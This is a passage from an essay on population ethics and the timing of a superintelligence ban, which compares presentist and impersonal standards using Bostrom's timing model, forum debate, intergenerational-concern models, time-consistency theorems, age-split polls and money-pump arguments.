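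Requiring public support could delay launch even longer. Presentism adds up everyone's gains and losses, but a vote only counts how many people gain. If everyone lives to exactly 80 and votes for their own longest life, only people with less than a year to live would lose from keeping the ban for one more year. So 79 out of 80 would vote to keep it, and the same share would do so every year, however safe launch became. But if the only choice in year 42 of the main example were between launching immediately and a permanent ban, everyone would vote to launch, since even a newborn could expect only 80 years under the ban and about 670 from a launch.

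Some researchers recommend a compromise for international agreements of this kind. The ban would last for a fixed period, after which an organisation set up at the start would specify the conditions for resuming development. Countries could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances. The fixed period protects people from an early launch, but when births and deaths are the only changes, the founders worry instead that launch will come too late. After the fixed period, the surviving founders would depend on conditions written when many of their generation were already dead. The withdrawal clause might help them more, at least in countries where the population is old and wants launch soon.

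## What changes if living people care about those not yet born

A presentist gives unborn people no weight of their own, but they can still count indirectly because many living people want their families, and humanity, to carry on. The calculations so far assumed that everyone wants only a longer life for themselves.

### The dispute over Bostrom's paper

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the forum version of Bostrom's paper that counting quality-adjusted life years misses other things ordinary people care about. He wrote that they want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end and may even want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but answered that while concern for children favours a later launch, people also care about their parents, which favours an earlier one. In the paper he guesses that the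 two might come to "roughly a wash". He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis of extinction risk that he had left for later.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, objected that a paper about "existing people" should not treat them as indifferent to the future of humanity. He pointed out that people make climate rules with the coming decades in mind and plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead. He also proposed asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. He was confident that practically all of them would call it a catastrophe.

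Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on these problems than on amenities for their current citizens, and that they leave later generations large debts. He thought "benefit the citizens alive now" comes closer to describing their conduct than "benefit all possible people equally". Habryka accepted that people care less about the future than about the present, but he thought this was very different from not minding extinction as long as the living are happy.

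His infertility test is useful because nobody alive loses any years of life. Some people would mind not having children of their own, and the last few decades without young workers would be grim. If a person still finds the case bad after setting those losses aside, the reason is concern for humanity's future.

### Children who exist and children who don't

Concern for living relatives doesn't change the presentist total if everyone receives about the same amount of it, because the total already counts parents and children equally. But it can change what individuals want.

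In the main example, everyone lives to 80, and the launch risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year. If a 60-year-old woman and her 30-year-old son each thought only of themselves, she would launch in year 20 and he would launch in year 50, just before their own deaths. If each valued the other's life as much as their own, both would choose year 20, which gives them 1,008 expected years between them, compared with 792 for year 50. People who care about their families would therefore vote more like presentists than like the selfish voters who always put launch off for another year.

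Bostrom's cancellation doesn't work for people who have not been conceived. A woman may worry about her future great-grandchildren, but they have no wishes about her that would offset her concern. They also lose nothing from a later launch, as long as it comes before they are old. Concern for them therefore favours waiting, at least for the first several decades.

### Giving up a tenth of one's life

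The commenter who found the error in Bostrom's table also tested how much a little concern for future generations would change Bostrom's dates. The commenter looked for the latest launch date at which people would lose no more than a tenth of the life expectancy they could have had.

If the launch risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for the living is 8 months away and gives them 1,120 expected years. If they give up a tenth of those years, they still have 1,008 and can wait 11 years to launch, by which time the risk has dropped to 6%, compared with about 19% at 8 months. Giving up a tenth delays every launch date in Bostrom's table by at least 4 years, and many by 10 to 20. Giving up half delays every date by at least 28 years.

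A tenth here comes to 112 years, nearly three times as long as the average person in the model has left without superintelligence. It seems small as a fraction only because the expected gain from launch is so large. The test also assumes this sacrifice rather than deriving it from how much people care, so it produces a delay even when safety research is making no progress and, as the commenter noted, the sacrifice would be pointless.

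### Putting a value on humanity's survival

Another approach is to suppose that each living person counts human extinction as a loss of B years of their own life, on top of their own death. Each year of delay removes r × p of launch risk, as before, but this is now worth r × p × (1,400 + B) years to each person. The cost of delay doesn't change. People who die during the wait lose their chance of a much longer life, but their wish for humanity to survive can still come true without them. Gains and losses now balance when

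r × p × (1 + m₁B) + m₁ = h₀ × (1 − p),

which gives the launch threshold

p* = (h₀ − m₁) / (h₀ + r(1 + m₁B)).

The table shows the effect in the main example.

| Value of humanity's survival to each person (B) | Launch threshold | The ban ends in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 52.3% | Year 42 |
| 40 years | 51.6% | Year 44 |
| 140 years | 50.0% | Year 47 |
| 1,400 years | 36.2% | Year 79 |
| 14,000 years | 8.8% | Year 219 |

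People who value humanity's survival as much as the 40 years that the average person has left (second row) wait only about a year longer than people who don't care about it at all. The ban lasts decades longer only if people value humanity's survival as much as centuries of their own lives. The effect is smaller when research is fast. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a B of 1,400 moves the end of the ban from year 15 to year 21.

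The last row applies a slightly stricter test than the formula, which would end the ban in year 211. A permanent ban also keeps humanity alive, so launch must be better than that option too, which requires p to be below 1,360/(1,400 + B). In this example, the second condition matters once B is above about 7,000.

By the same method, someone planning from the first day would accept the commenter's 11-year wait only if they valued humanity's survival at about 2,600 years of their own life.

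All of this assumes that people's wishes count even when they concern events after their death. Habryka read Bostrom's paper as counting only what the living experience, which would exclude such wishes. Suppose humanity's survival is worth 1,400 years only to people who live to see humanity survive the launch. The ban in the main example then ends in year 39, three years earlier than if nobody cared, because people lose even more by dying before launch. So the same amount of concern can shorten the ban slightly or nearly double its length, depending on whether wishes about events after a person's death count.

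### Founders who want more patience than they will get

With a constant death rate, the people alive at every date agree on when to launch if they don't care about humanity's survival, but they can disagree if they do. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the death rate is 1 in 40 and B is 1,400, the founders plan to launch in year 17, but their successors, who care about humanity just as much, launch in year 15.

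The founders have a 35% chance of dying before year 17, so the longer life that a launch would bring them counts for less in their plan. Their wish for humanity to survive keeps its full weight, because it doesn't depend on their being alive. By year 15, a presentist no longer gives weight to what the dead founders wanted, so everyone whose wishes still count is alive to benefit from a launch.

The disagreement is much larger in the main example. With a B of 1,400, the founders would prefer never to lift the ban. A permanent ban is worth 1,440 years to them, 40 for the average time each has left to live and 1,400 for keeping humanity alive, while the best launch date within their lifetimes, year 53, is worth only 1,029. But the people of year 79 launch at a risk of 36%, because launching is worth 1,788 years to them and a permanent ban is worth 1,440. When people cared only about themselves,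 the founders wanted an earlier launch than their successors, but enough concern for humanity reverses this.

The economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak studied the same kind of conflict in *On Second-Best National Saving and Game-Equilibrium Growth* (1968). In their model, each generation favours itself over all later ones, but weighs its children and grandchildren much more evenly against each other. When the children grow up, they favour themselves over their own children. Each generation therefore wants the next one to save more than it will.

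In *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?* (1974), Robert Barro instead assumed that parents care about their children's welfare, which depends in turn on the welfare of their own children, and so on. Parents care about their great-grandchildren only through this chain.

Suppose the second generation could launch a superintelligence in a way that brings it a benefit of 100 but costs the third generation 200. In both models, each generation gives the next one a quarter of the weight it gives itself. The models differ in how much weight the first generation gives the third. (For simplicity, the Phelps and Pollak case here treats all later generations equally.)

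| Form of concern | First generation's weights for the second and third | First generation's verdict | Second generation's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phelps and Pollak | 1/4 and 1/4 | 25 − 50 = −25, against | 100 − 50 = 50, in favour |
| Barro | 1/4 and 1/16 | 25 − 12.5 = 12.5, in favour | 100 − 50 = 50, in favour |

Barro's form of concern restores consistency because the weight shrinks by the same factor with each generation. The second generation matters four times as much as the third, whether the first or the second generation is judging. Strotz found that people keep their plans only if they discount exponentially, and Barro's form applies the same discounting to generations instead of years.

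It also works for the ban if the death rate is constant. Suppose everyone who dies leaves one heir, whose life they value half as much as their own, and each heir feels the same way about the next. After a successful launch, all future heirs together are worth 700 + 350 + 175 + … = 1,400 years to a founder, the same as B in the earlier example. The ban again ends in year 15, but now the founders also want it to end then.

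In an ageing population, chains of concern like this would reduce the slippage but not remove it, because the founders would still value newcomers less than they value themselves. The slippage would disappear only if people valued their heirs as much as themselves.

The founders in Barro's model agree with their successors partly because they care little about distant descendants. If each heir counts half as much as the last, a descendant ten generations away counts about a thousandth as much as the founder, so the founders have little objection when a later generation puts its own descendants at risk.

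### How much people care

One commenter argued that people's behaviour shows little concern for the distant future. They are having fewer children, they don't seem to plan their finances far ahead, and emissions keep rising after decades of climate debate. The commenter accepted that most people have some concern for humanity's future, but doubted that this concern could outweigh their interest in whether they will develop Alzheimer's or their parents will die.

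These are weak measures of B. A couple with one child may still be horrified by the thought of a world without children. A person who cuts their own emissions bears the whole burden and barely changes the climate, so even people who care a great deal have reason to leave the effort to others. Public debt is also weak evidence, since Barro argues that parents who care about their children will respond to government borrowing by leaving them more.

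People's reactions to the go/no-go comparison suggest a much larger number. Someone who prefers a permanent ban to a 10% risk of extinction in return for 1,400 years of life must value humanity's survival at more than 12,200 years. But they may not believe they would get the 1,400 years, or may not think a life 35 times as long is 35 times as good.

The most direct evidence comes from Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants thought the step from no deaths to 80% dead was worse than the step from 80% to 100%. They concluded that people don't find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

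Taken literally, this answer puts an upper limit on B. If the deaths of 80% of people are worse than the deaths of the other 20% plus the loss of humanity's future, that future must be worth less than the lives of 60% of people now alive. If each person has 40 years left, B would be less than 24 years, which would delay launch in the main example by less than one year. Participants surely did not make this calculation, and ranking outcomes morally is different from offering to give up years of one's own life. More participants found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, or when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. The sterilisation version is close to Habryka's infertility test, and it moved answers in the direction he expected.

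### Do older people want an earlier launch?

If people are self-interested, older people should want launch sooner. Polls in the United States offer a rough check, though we can infer little about B from them. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% of registered voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. People who cared only about themselves could give the same answers if they thought the launch risk was still too high.

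The most relevant figures by age come from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults. It describes superhuman AI as far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. About 64% of respondents said nobody should ever develop it, or that developers should first confirm it is safe and controllable. This group was older than average, with 45% aged 55 or over. Another 16% wanted development to proceed through normal business processes or as fast as possible, and this group was younger than average, with 39% aged 18 to 34. If people had answered out of self-interest, the first group would have been younger than average and the second older.

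In the same survey, 58% of respondents said that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI and 22% said it was a bad one, while 66% said that the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to. The published results don't break these answers down by age.

Polls about AI in general give conflicting results on whether older people are more cautious. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to favour forging ahead, although majorities of both groups wanted caution. But in another, described in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, the over-65s were more likely than the under-30s to say the use of AI is moving too fast.

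Older Americans don't seem to doubt that AI will help medicine. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 63% of people aged 65 and over expect AI to have a positive impact on medical research over the next ten years, compared with 43% of those under 30. In the summer of 2026, 30% of the older group expected AI's overall impact on the country to be negative, compared with 47% of the younger group. But better medical research is far less than a cure for ageing, and older respondents may not expect even a successful superintelligence to arrive in time to help them.

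Older people may feel that they still have something to gain from a launch, even after a full life. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over as evidence against the view that years beyond about seventy add little to a life. The researchers asked how much of a remaining year the patients would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two thirds would give up a month at most. Patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

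Bostrom also warns that what people say they want may differ from what would be best for them. Older people may think the launch is riskier than younger people do, or they may be putting their grandchildren first. The polls cannot separate these explanations, because none included a choice between an earlier, riskier launch and a later, safer one.

A single survey also cannot distinguish the effect of being old from the effect of having been born in a particular decade. If today's young adults are keener on superhuman AI because they grew up with chatbots, they may stay keener as they age. Later populations would then be more willing to end a ban than we would expect from their death rates alone.

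## Whether repeated verdicts reach the impersonal answer

In the main example, each new verdict delays launch a little longer. An impersonal view, which also counts the people who might come to exist, favours a long wait too. By year 42, when the delays end, more than half of the people who count were born after the ban began. So presentists who keep applying their standard to whoever is alive might move towards the impersonal date without adopting the impersonal view. Or they might look for a standard that stays consistent over time and find that only an impersonal one does.

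### The impersonal timing rule

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates the loss, on an impersonal view, from delaying the technology for settling other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

He argued that avoiding extinction still matters more than hurrying, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years would lose less than 1% of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. Existential risk covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. He wrote that a utilitarian's whole task can be summed up in the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

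A superintelligence ban does not minimise this risk by lasting as long as possible, because a pandemic, a war or an asteroid might kill everyone in the meantime. Let d be the yearly probability of extinction from such causes, and suppose that a successful launch reduces it to zero. If launch happens in year t, humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

e^(−dt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)).

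Another year of waiting removes r × p of launch risk. It also adds a chance d of extinction before launch, which would cost humanity its 1 − p chance of a successful one. The best date comes when r × p = d × (1 − p), so the launch threshold is

p* = d / (d + r).

In his paper on timing, Bostrom cites an earlier minimal model with the same rule, that people should launch once the proportional gain in safety from waiting falls to the level of the background risk of extinction.

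This is the presentist threshold, (h₀ − m₁)/(h₀ + r), with d in place of the death rate and zero in place of m₁. The two rules give different dates mainly because a person's yearly chance of dying is much higher than humanity's yearly chance of extinction. In a population where everyone lives to 80, a person's chance averages 1 in 80. If humanity's is 1 in 1,000, humanity can wait far longer for a safer launch. The threshold is then 9% if the launch risk falls by 1% a year, and 0.9% if it falls by 10%.

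The rule never supports a permanent ban. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average without a launch. If safety research stopped for good, r would be zero and the threshold would be 100%, so under the rule people should launch immediately even at a risk of 99%.

That result depends on assuming that the centuries humanity would live under the ban are worth nothing next to what a launch could bring. Suppose instead that a successful launch is worth S years of humanity's life under the ban. The threshold becomes (d − 1/S)/(d + r). If S is 10,000 years, this delays launch in the main example by only about ten years. If S is 1,000 years or less, the ban should never end.

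Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also found that a permanent ban can be best. In their model, a planner acting on behalf of humankind may prefer never to develop AI that could replace all human labour if nothing can bring the extinction risk down to zero. Their baseline assumes a limit to how good a year of life can be. Without that limit, the gains from a good outcome can outweigh the risk of extinction.

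### Four dates for one ban

The table compares the launch dates for the main example, where the launch risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year. The last column gives humanity's chance of surviving the wait and the launch if the background risk is 0.1% a year.

| Standard | Launch date | Launch risk by then | Humanity's chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presentism, constant death rate | Year 14 | 69% | 30% |
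| Presentism, first plan when everyone lives to 80 | Year 25 | 62% | 37% |
| Presentism, rolling verdict when everyone lives to 80 | Year 42 | 52% | 46% |
| Impersonal view | Year 217 | 9% | 73% |

Repeated verdicts move the launch date from year 25 toward the impersonal answer of year 217, but they cover less than a tenth of the distance. They close about a quarter of the gap in humanity's chance of survival, because an early year of research removes more risk than a later one. Another year of waiting lowers the launch risk by about 0.6 percentage points in year 25, but by only 0.09 in year 217.

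If the background risk were 0.01% a year, the impersonal date would be about year 437, and repeated verdicts would lead to a launch even longer before it. The dates are closer together when research is faster. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, repeated verdicts lead to a launch in year 15, and the impersonal date is year 38.

The rolling verdict stops early because births keep the population's yearly death rate at 1 in 80. A population like this would wait until year 217 only if its yearly death rate were about 1 in 560.

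A higher background risk would also leave the two standards with different launch dates. At 1.1% a year, the impersonal date would be year 42, but presentists would launch in year 16. They would add the background risk to their own death rate, since any extinction would kill the living too. Even a background risk of 0.1% a year would bring their date forward from year 42 to year 39.

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that when speed and safety conflict, a total utilitarian (who wants the greatest sum of welfare) should always choose safety. A person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe. In the main example, the founders would get an average of 385 expected years from a launch in year 25. They would get at most 40 from a launch in year 217, because all of them would have died long before then.

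### When the two standards agree

The presentist launch date approaches the impersonal one if human extinction becomes the only cause of death. The table gives the presentist launch dates for the main example, assuming that medicine cuts other deaths under the ban, nobody dies after a successful launch, and the background risk is again 0.1% a year.

| Yearly deaths from causes other than extinction | Launch threshold | Launch date |
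| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 80 | 57% | Year 33 |
| 1 in 200 | 37% | Year 76 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | Year 156 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | Year 208 |
| None | 9% | Year 217 |

In the last row, h₀ equals d and m₁ is zero, so the two thresholds are the same. A woman who can die only if humanity does has the same yearly chance of missing a successful launch as humanity, and a successful launch gives both an unlimited future. Even if she thinks only of herself, she will therefore choose the date that is best for humanity's survival.

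She can reach this verdict without caring about future generations. Suppose a launch would leave everyone alive but infertile. A presentist could still welcome it if the living were happy, but on an impersonal view the loss of all the people who might have been born would also count. This disagreement doesn't show up in the timing model because its only outcomes are that everyone dies or everyone survives.

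Presentists can even be the more cautious side. Suppose medicine has already cut ordinary deaths to 1 in 1,400 a year, and a launch would not cut them further. The launch would then benefit the living only by removing the 0.1% risk of extinction, and they would launch in year 223, six years after the impersonal date. They wait longer because they expect to enjoy the extra safety for only 1,400 years, whereas humanity would have it indefinitely.

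These cases are very different from the world in which anyone would adopt a ban. At an annual death rate of 1 in 1,000, the average person would live for centuries, and presentists would still launch about 60 years before the impersonal date.

### A planner who keeps changing the plan

Consistency might do what repetition does not. Economists have asked what a planner's standard must look like if the best plan today is to remain the best plan later. Calvo and Obstfeld (1985), in *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Uncertain Lifetimes*, answered this for a planner who divides an economy's output among everyone alive and everyone yet to be born. (The paper is an earlier version of their 1988 article.)

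People in the model discount their own future welfare, and it seems natural to measure a living person's prospects from today and an unborn person's from birth. The paper proves that a planner who does this will revise the plan once the unborn person is born.

Suppose Ruth is born in year 10 and Leo in year 30. The planner must decide how to divide some goods between them in year 30, and everyone discounts their own future at 3% a year. In year 0, before either is born, the planner discounts Ruth's welfare at age twenty back to her birth, which leaves 55% of its value, and counts Leo's welfare as a newborn in full. Once Ruth is alive, the planner discounts her welfare only back to the present, so its weight grows.

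| Year in which the planner decides | Weight on Ruth, if the living are valued from today | Weight on Ruth, if everyone is valued from birth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Leo's weight stays at 1. Under the first method, the planner in year 30 therefore gives Ruth goods that the original plan had reserved for Leo, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

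The general proof divides the value of the plan in year 0 into parts. One is the welfare that people will have enjoyed by some later year T, which nothing the planner does after year T can change. Another is the plan's value as the planner will measure it in year T. Under the natural method there is also a remainder, which depends on what happens after year T to people born before T. Only the planner of year 0 takes this remainder into account, so in general the two planners choose differently.

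If the planner values every life from its birth date, including the lives of people already alive, whatever is best in year 0 is still best in year T. Calvo and Obstfeld admit that this may seem unnatural, since the planner is concerned with what happens to people from now on. At a discount rate of 3%, a 60-year-old's welfare today counts for 17% as much as a newborn's. The planner can offset this by also discounting later generations at 3% a year. Everyone alive at a given date then gets the same weight, but people born later count for less from birth.

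Presentism produces a larger jump even without discounting, since each child's weight rises from zero to full at birth. To apply the remedy, a presentist would have to choose weights that do not change when somebody is born, for example by counting Ruth and Leo fully from year 0.

But never counting newcomers would be just as consistent. If people always judge the ban by what it does for its founders, even when few founders are left, launch in the main example stays in year 25, because the date moves later only when newcomers are counted. This standard is hard to defend, since by year 60 it would ignore everyone under 60.

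Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, makes a more appealing argument for giving the past some weight. Economists usually expect a rational person to look only forward, but the paper argues that this is the wrong ideal for a group, and that a society's later judgments should respect its earlier ones. Under the ban, a population that fully respected the founders' judgment would launch in year 25, almost two centuries away from the impersonal date.

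Consistency can also conflict with fairness. *Time-consistent fair social choice* (2023) proves that, when people all have the same preferences, no ranking of outcomes can at once be consistent over time, treat two outcomes as equally good whenever everyone is indifferent between them, and favour certain transfers from better-off people to the worst-off. Anyone who insists on consistency may have to give up one of the other two properties.

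### People who are never born

Even if presentists accept the remedy and count everyone who will ever exist, fully and from the start, they may still disagree with the impersonal view about extinction.

In Calvo and Obstfeld's model, the same number of people are born at every moment whatever the planner does. The planner's choices affect how well Ruth and Leo live, but not whether they are born. But if a launch fails in year 25, Leo is never born, so a planner who counts everyone who will exist does not count him.

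Adding up welfare makes the gap easy to miss because it treats Leo's absence as a life worth zero, which is a further assumption. On that assumption, if he would have had 80 good years, the total is 80 years lower without him. Someone who rejects it can say that Leo would have mattered as much as anyone had he existed, but that nobody has lost those 80 years because he never will exist.

Habryka's infertility test separates the two positions. A planner may count every person who ever exists, with fixed weights, and find that the end of births makes nobody worse off. To find a loss, the planner must also assume that additional good lives make an outcome better.

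A planner who rejects the premise needs some way to compare outcomes that contain different people, and consistency over time does not provide one. A launch in year 25 would lead to different children than a launch in year 42, so comparing how each person fares under the two plans works only for people already conceived.

### From consistency to the total view

Some theorems derive an impersonal view from consistency and further premises. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist demographic norms and parenting rights*, studied decisions that are made in stages, involve chance, and affect how many other people will exist. He required that a choice that is right in the original plan still be right when the time comes to make it.

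He added to this a form of ethical liberalism (roughly, if a choice affects only one person, the better option is the one that is better for that person), a weak continuity condition, and the premise that distant ancestors are ethically irrelevant to present decisions. Together these lead to classical utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total welfare.

The status of people who never exist still has to be assumed. In *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) explicitly treat non-existence as one possible outcome for a potential person and, following Hammond's earlier paper, set its value at zero. Any life with a positive value is then better than non-existence, so extinction is a loss even if it harms nobody alive.

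Their standard stays consistent over time even when policy determines the size of each generation. It gives less weight to later generations only because humanity may go extinct before they are born. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, a life that starts in 35 years keeps 97% of its weight, whereas an ordinary discount rate of 2% a year would halve it. But they assume that human action has almost no effect on the risk of extinction, so their discounting accounts for asteroids and supervolcanoes but not for the risk people would take by launching a superintelligence.

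Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, started from the premise that how well the dead fared should not affect how we rank the options still open. They derived a family of views that includes the total view and found that their framework rules out giving later generations less weight merely because they come later.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson also state a related theorem, with all its premises, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (2001). They rank complete histories of the world by the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives.

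| Premise | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Strong Pareto | If two histories contain the same people, and some fare better in the first while nobody fares worse, the first is better. If everyone fares equally well in both, the two are equally good. |
| Continuity | Small changes in welfare do not cause sudden jumps in the ranking. |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which person has which life. |
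| Critical levels | For every history, there is a level of lifetime welfare at which one extra person makes it neither better nor worse. |
| Existence independence | People whose lives are the same in both histories have no effect on the ranking, and would have none if they had never lived. |

Existence independence lets each generation judge without studying its ancestors. The paper's example is parents who must choose between helping a disabled child and having a second child. On a view that ranks histories by average welfare, the right choice can depend on whether Euclid had a good life. If his welfare was 4, the average is 5 with one child and 4 with two, so one child is better. If it was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so two children are better. Just as the parents should not need to know about Euclid's life, the people of year 42 should not need to know how happy the dead founders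 were before deciding whether to launch.

Only one family of views satisfies all five premises. These views subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's lifetime welfare and then add up the results. They may also give extra weight to people who are badly off. A further premise, that a given gain in welfare is equally good whoever receives it, rules out this extra weight. With that premise and a critical level of zero, the result is the total view.

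A presentist would reject anonymity first. Suppose one policy gives a living man a long life and a woman born later a short one, while another policy swaps the two lives. A presentist today prefers the first policy, but anonymity makes the two policies equally good. So the theorem excludes presentism by assuming a premise about who matters, and it gives someone who doubts that premise no reason to accept the conclusion.

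The principle of neutrality, on which there is no moral reason to create people with good lives, also conflicts with a single critical level. Suppose adding Ruth makes the world neither better nor worse, whether she has 60 good years or 80. Both outcomes are then exactly as good as the world without her, and so as good as each other. But by strong Pareto, the outcome in which she has 80 years is better. Defenders of neutrality have to say that some outcomes are neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as each other, which the theorem does not allow.

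Someone who accepts all five premises still has to choose the critical level. If it is set at 80 good years of life, lives of 1,400 years after a successful launch would add a great deal of value, and an ordinary lifetime under the ban would add none. If it were above 1,400, every person born after a successful launch would make the world worse, and extinction might be an improvement. The theorem therefore supports the impersonal date only if the critical level is well below people's welfare after launch.

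Blackorby and colleagues favour a positive critical level. A level of zero leads to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. But a positive level can make it better to create one miserable person than four people with lives worth living. If the level is 30, one person with a welfare of −30 contributes −60, while four people with a welfare of 10 contribute −20 each, or −80 in total.

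One way to reach a critical level of zero is to rule out negative levels and assume that creating a person with a life worth living always improves the world if nobody else is affected. A presentist who disputes the total view is unlikely to accept that assumption. The authors themselves deny that people benefit from being created, since someone who never exists has no interests. They hold that an extra life can make the world better without being better for the person who lives it.

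### Looking only forward

Another consistency argument applies to the rolling verdict because presentists stop counting people when they die. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Intertemporally Consistent Population Ethics*, asked when a judgment based only on present and future welfare agrees with a single ranking of complete histories. Given some basic assumptions, the ranking must add up welfare with a critical level of zero, though it may discount people's welfare by their date of birth.

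A positive critical level causes trouble for someone who looks only at the future. Suppose the critical level is 30 years, and a 60-year-old woman can expect to live another 20. Over her whole life, she contributes 50 years if she lives to 80 (80 − 30) and 30 if she dies today (60 − 30), so it is better that she lives. But someone who applies the same critical level to only her remaining years gets 20 − 30 = −10, and concludes that it would be better if she died. To avoid this, they have to count the 60 years she has already lived. With a critical level of zero, they can ignore those years and still get the right answer.

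So if presentists want to keep ignoring the dead, and also want their verdicts to fit a single ranking of histories that meets these assumptions, they must accept something like the total view. If its discount on later births is small, that view also recommends a launch centuries away. But it leads to the repugnant conclusion, and for this reason Blackorby and colleagues concluded that an acceptable standard must give the past some weight.

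## Whether changing verdicts count against presentism

A presentist can avoid the total view by giving up a single ranking of histories and letting the verdict change as people are born and die. Critics think these changes are a sign that presentism is mistaken.

### A curriculum for children not yet born

In 2026 a village school board chooses a curriculum for the pupils who will start in 2033, none of whom has been conceived yet. One curriculum is excellent, and the other will leave many pupils barely able to read but save each household a few pounds. If we set aside what the villagers want for their future children, a presentist on the board should vote for the bad one. By 2029 the pupils are alive and count in full, so by the same standard she should vote to replace it. The only change is that the pupils now exist, and it seems perverse for her to ignore their need to read in 2026 when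 she is certain she will have to respect it by 2029.

The best reply is that people can have different aims at different times without being confused. A football manager who has agreed to join a rival club in July still tries to beat it in May. Similarly, the boards of 2026 and 2029 each act for the people alive at the time, so logic doesn't require them to reach the same verdict.

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1997) described saving in roughly this way, as a game between generations that each favour themselves. But his generations know that they ought to treat all generations equally, and are unwilling to sacrifice themselves completely to that duty. Arrow's account therefore explains each generation's separate aims by a limit on how far people live up to morality, whereas a presentist says that morality itself is partial to the living.

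The reply also has to deal with cases where everyone suffers because each judge follows their own aims. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if everyone's aims under the theory are achieved less well when all successfully follow it than when nobody does. Suppose two parents can each save either their own child from an injury or the other's child from a worse one. If both put their own child first, both children suffer the worse injury. Parfit did not think this defect refutes the theory that each person should pursue their own interests, because that theory is meant to guide each person separately. But he thought a morality with this defect needed revision, because a morality is for everyone to follow together. Presentism is a moral view, so by this standard it would need revision if it had the defect.

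The reply about different judges still holds in the endless case, where the launch risk is stuck at 30%, success brings 80 years, and every population postpones launch. Each population gets an average of 40 years instead of the 56 it could have had by launching immediately. Unlike either parent in Parfit's example, any of these populations could do better alone, by launching. They wait because they wrongly expect their successors to keep to the schedule. Waiting is better than an immediate launch only if launch comes within 48 years, so a population that foresaw a longer delay would launch straight away. If everyone predicts correctly, the ban therefore lasts at most 48 years and the founders get an average of at least 56. In the version with a risk of 0.1%, the ban lasts at most 58 days.

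Presentists do worse when the benefits of a sacrifice go only to later people. Suppose each generation could give up one year of life per person to pay for safety research. The research pays off after they have died and adds three years to each life in the next generation. No presentist generation would do this. If every generation did, the first would lose a year per person and each later one would gain a net two. Presentism still isn't self-defeating by Parfit's definition, because the first generation is better off when everyone is a presentist. But every other generation has reason to wish that its predecessors had held a different view.

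### Paying twice

Philosophers often test whether preferences are rational by asking whether a trader could exploit them. Suppose a woman prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. She has an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. She is back where she started but three pence poorer, and the trader can repeat this "money pump".

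A presentist's preferences aren't cyclic at any one time, but a trader might profit just as much from how they change over time. Suppose the village already owns the excellent textbooks. In 2026 a publisher offers to buy them for £10,000 and supply the bad ones free. The presentist board accepts, since nobody alive will use either set. In 2029 the publisher offers to sell the good books back for £50,000, and the board accepts again. The village ends up with the same books and £40,000 less.

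A board that looks ahead can refuse the first offer. Most of the taxpayers of 2029 are already alive in 2026, so a presentist counts the £50,000 they will have to pay. The publisher could avoid this by waiting 150 years to sell the books back, when different people would pay. The first villagers would then gain £10,000 and the later ones would lose £50,000, but neither group would have acted against its own aims, so neither would have been irrational. The later villagers may still have a complaint about fairness, much like Jefferson's on behalf of a generation that inherits debts.

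If one political party builds a road and a rival party digs it up after taking power, the contractor profits twice. We would call this wasteful, but we wouldn't conclude that either party's beliefs were incoherent. The money-pump argument is much stronger against one person who makes both trades, and under a superintelligence ban many people would make both. In the main example, 68% of those who postpone the launch in year 25 were alive when the founders set the date. If they paid engineers to prepare for a launch and then to stand down, they would have paid twice for a plan they should have known wouldn't last.

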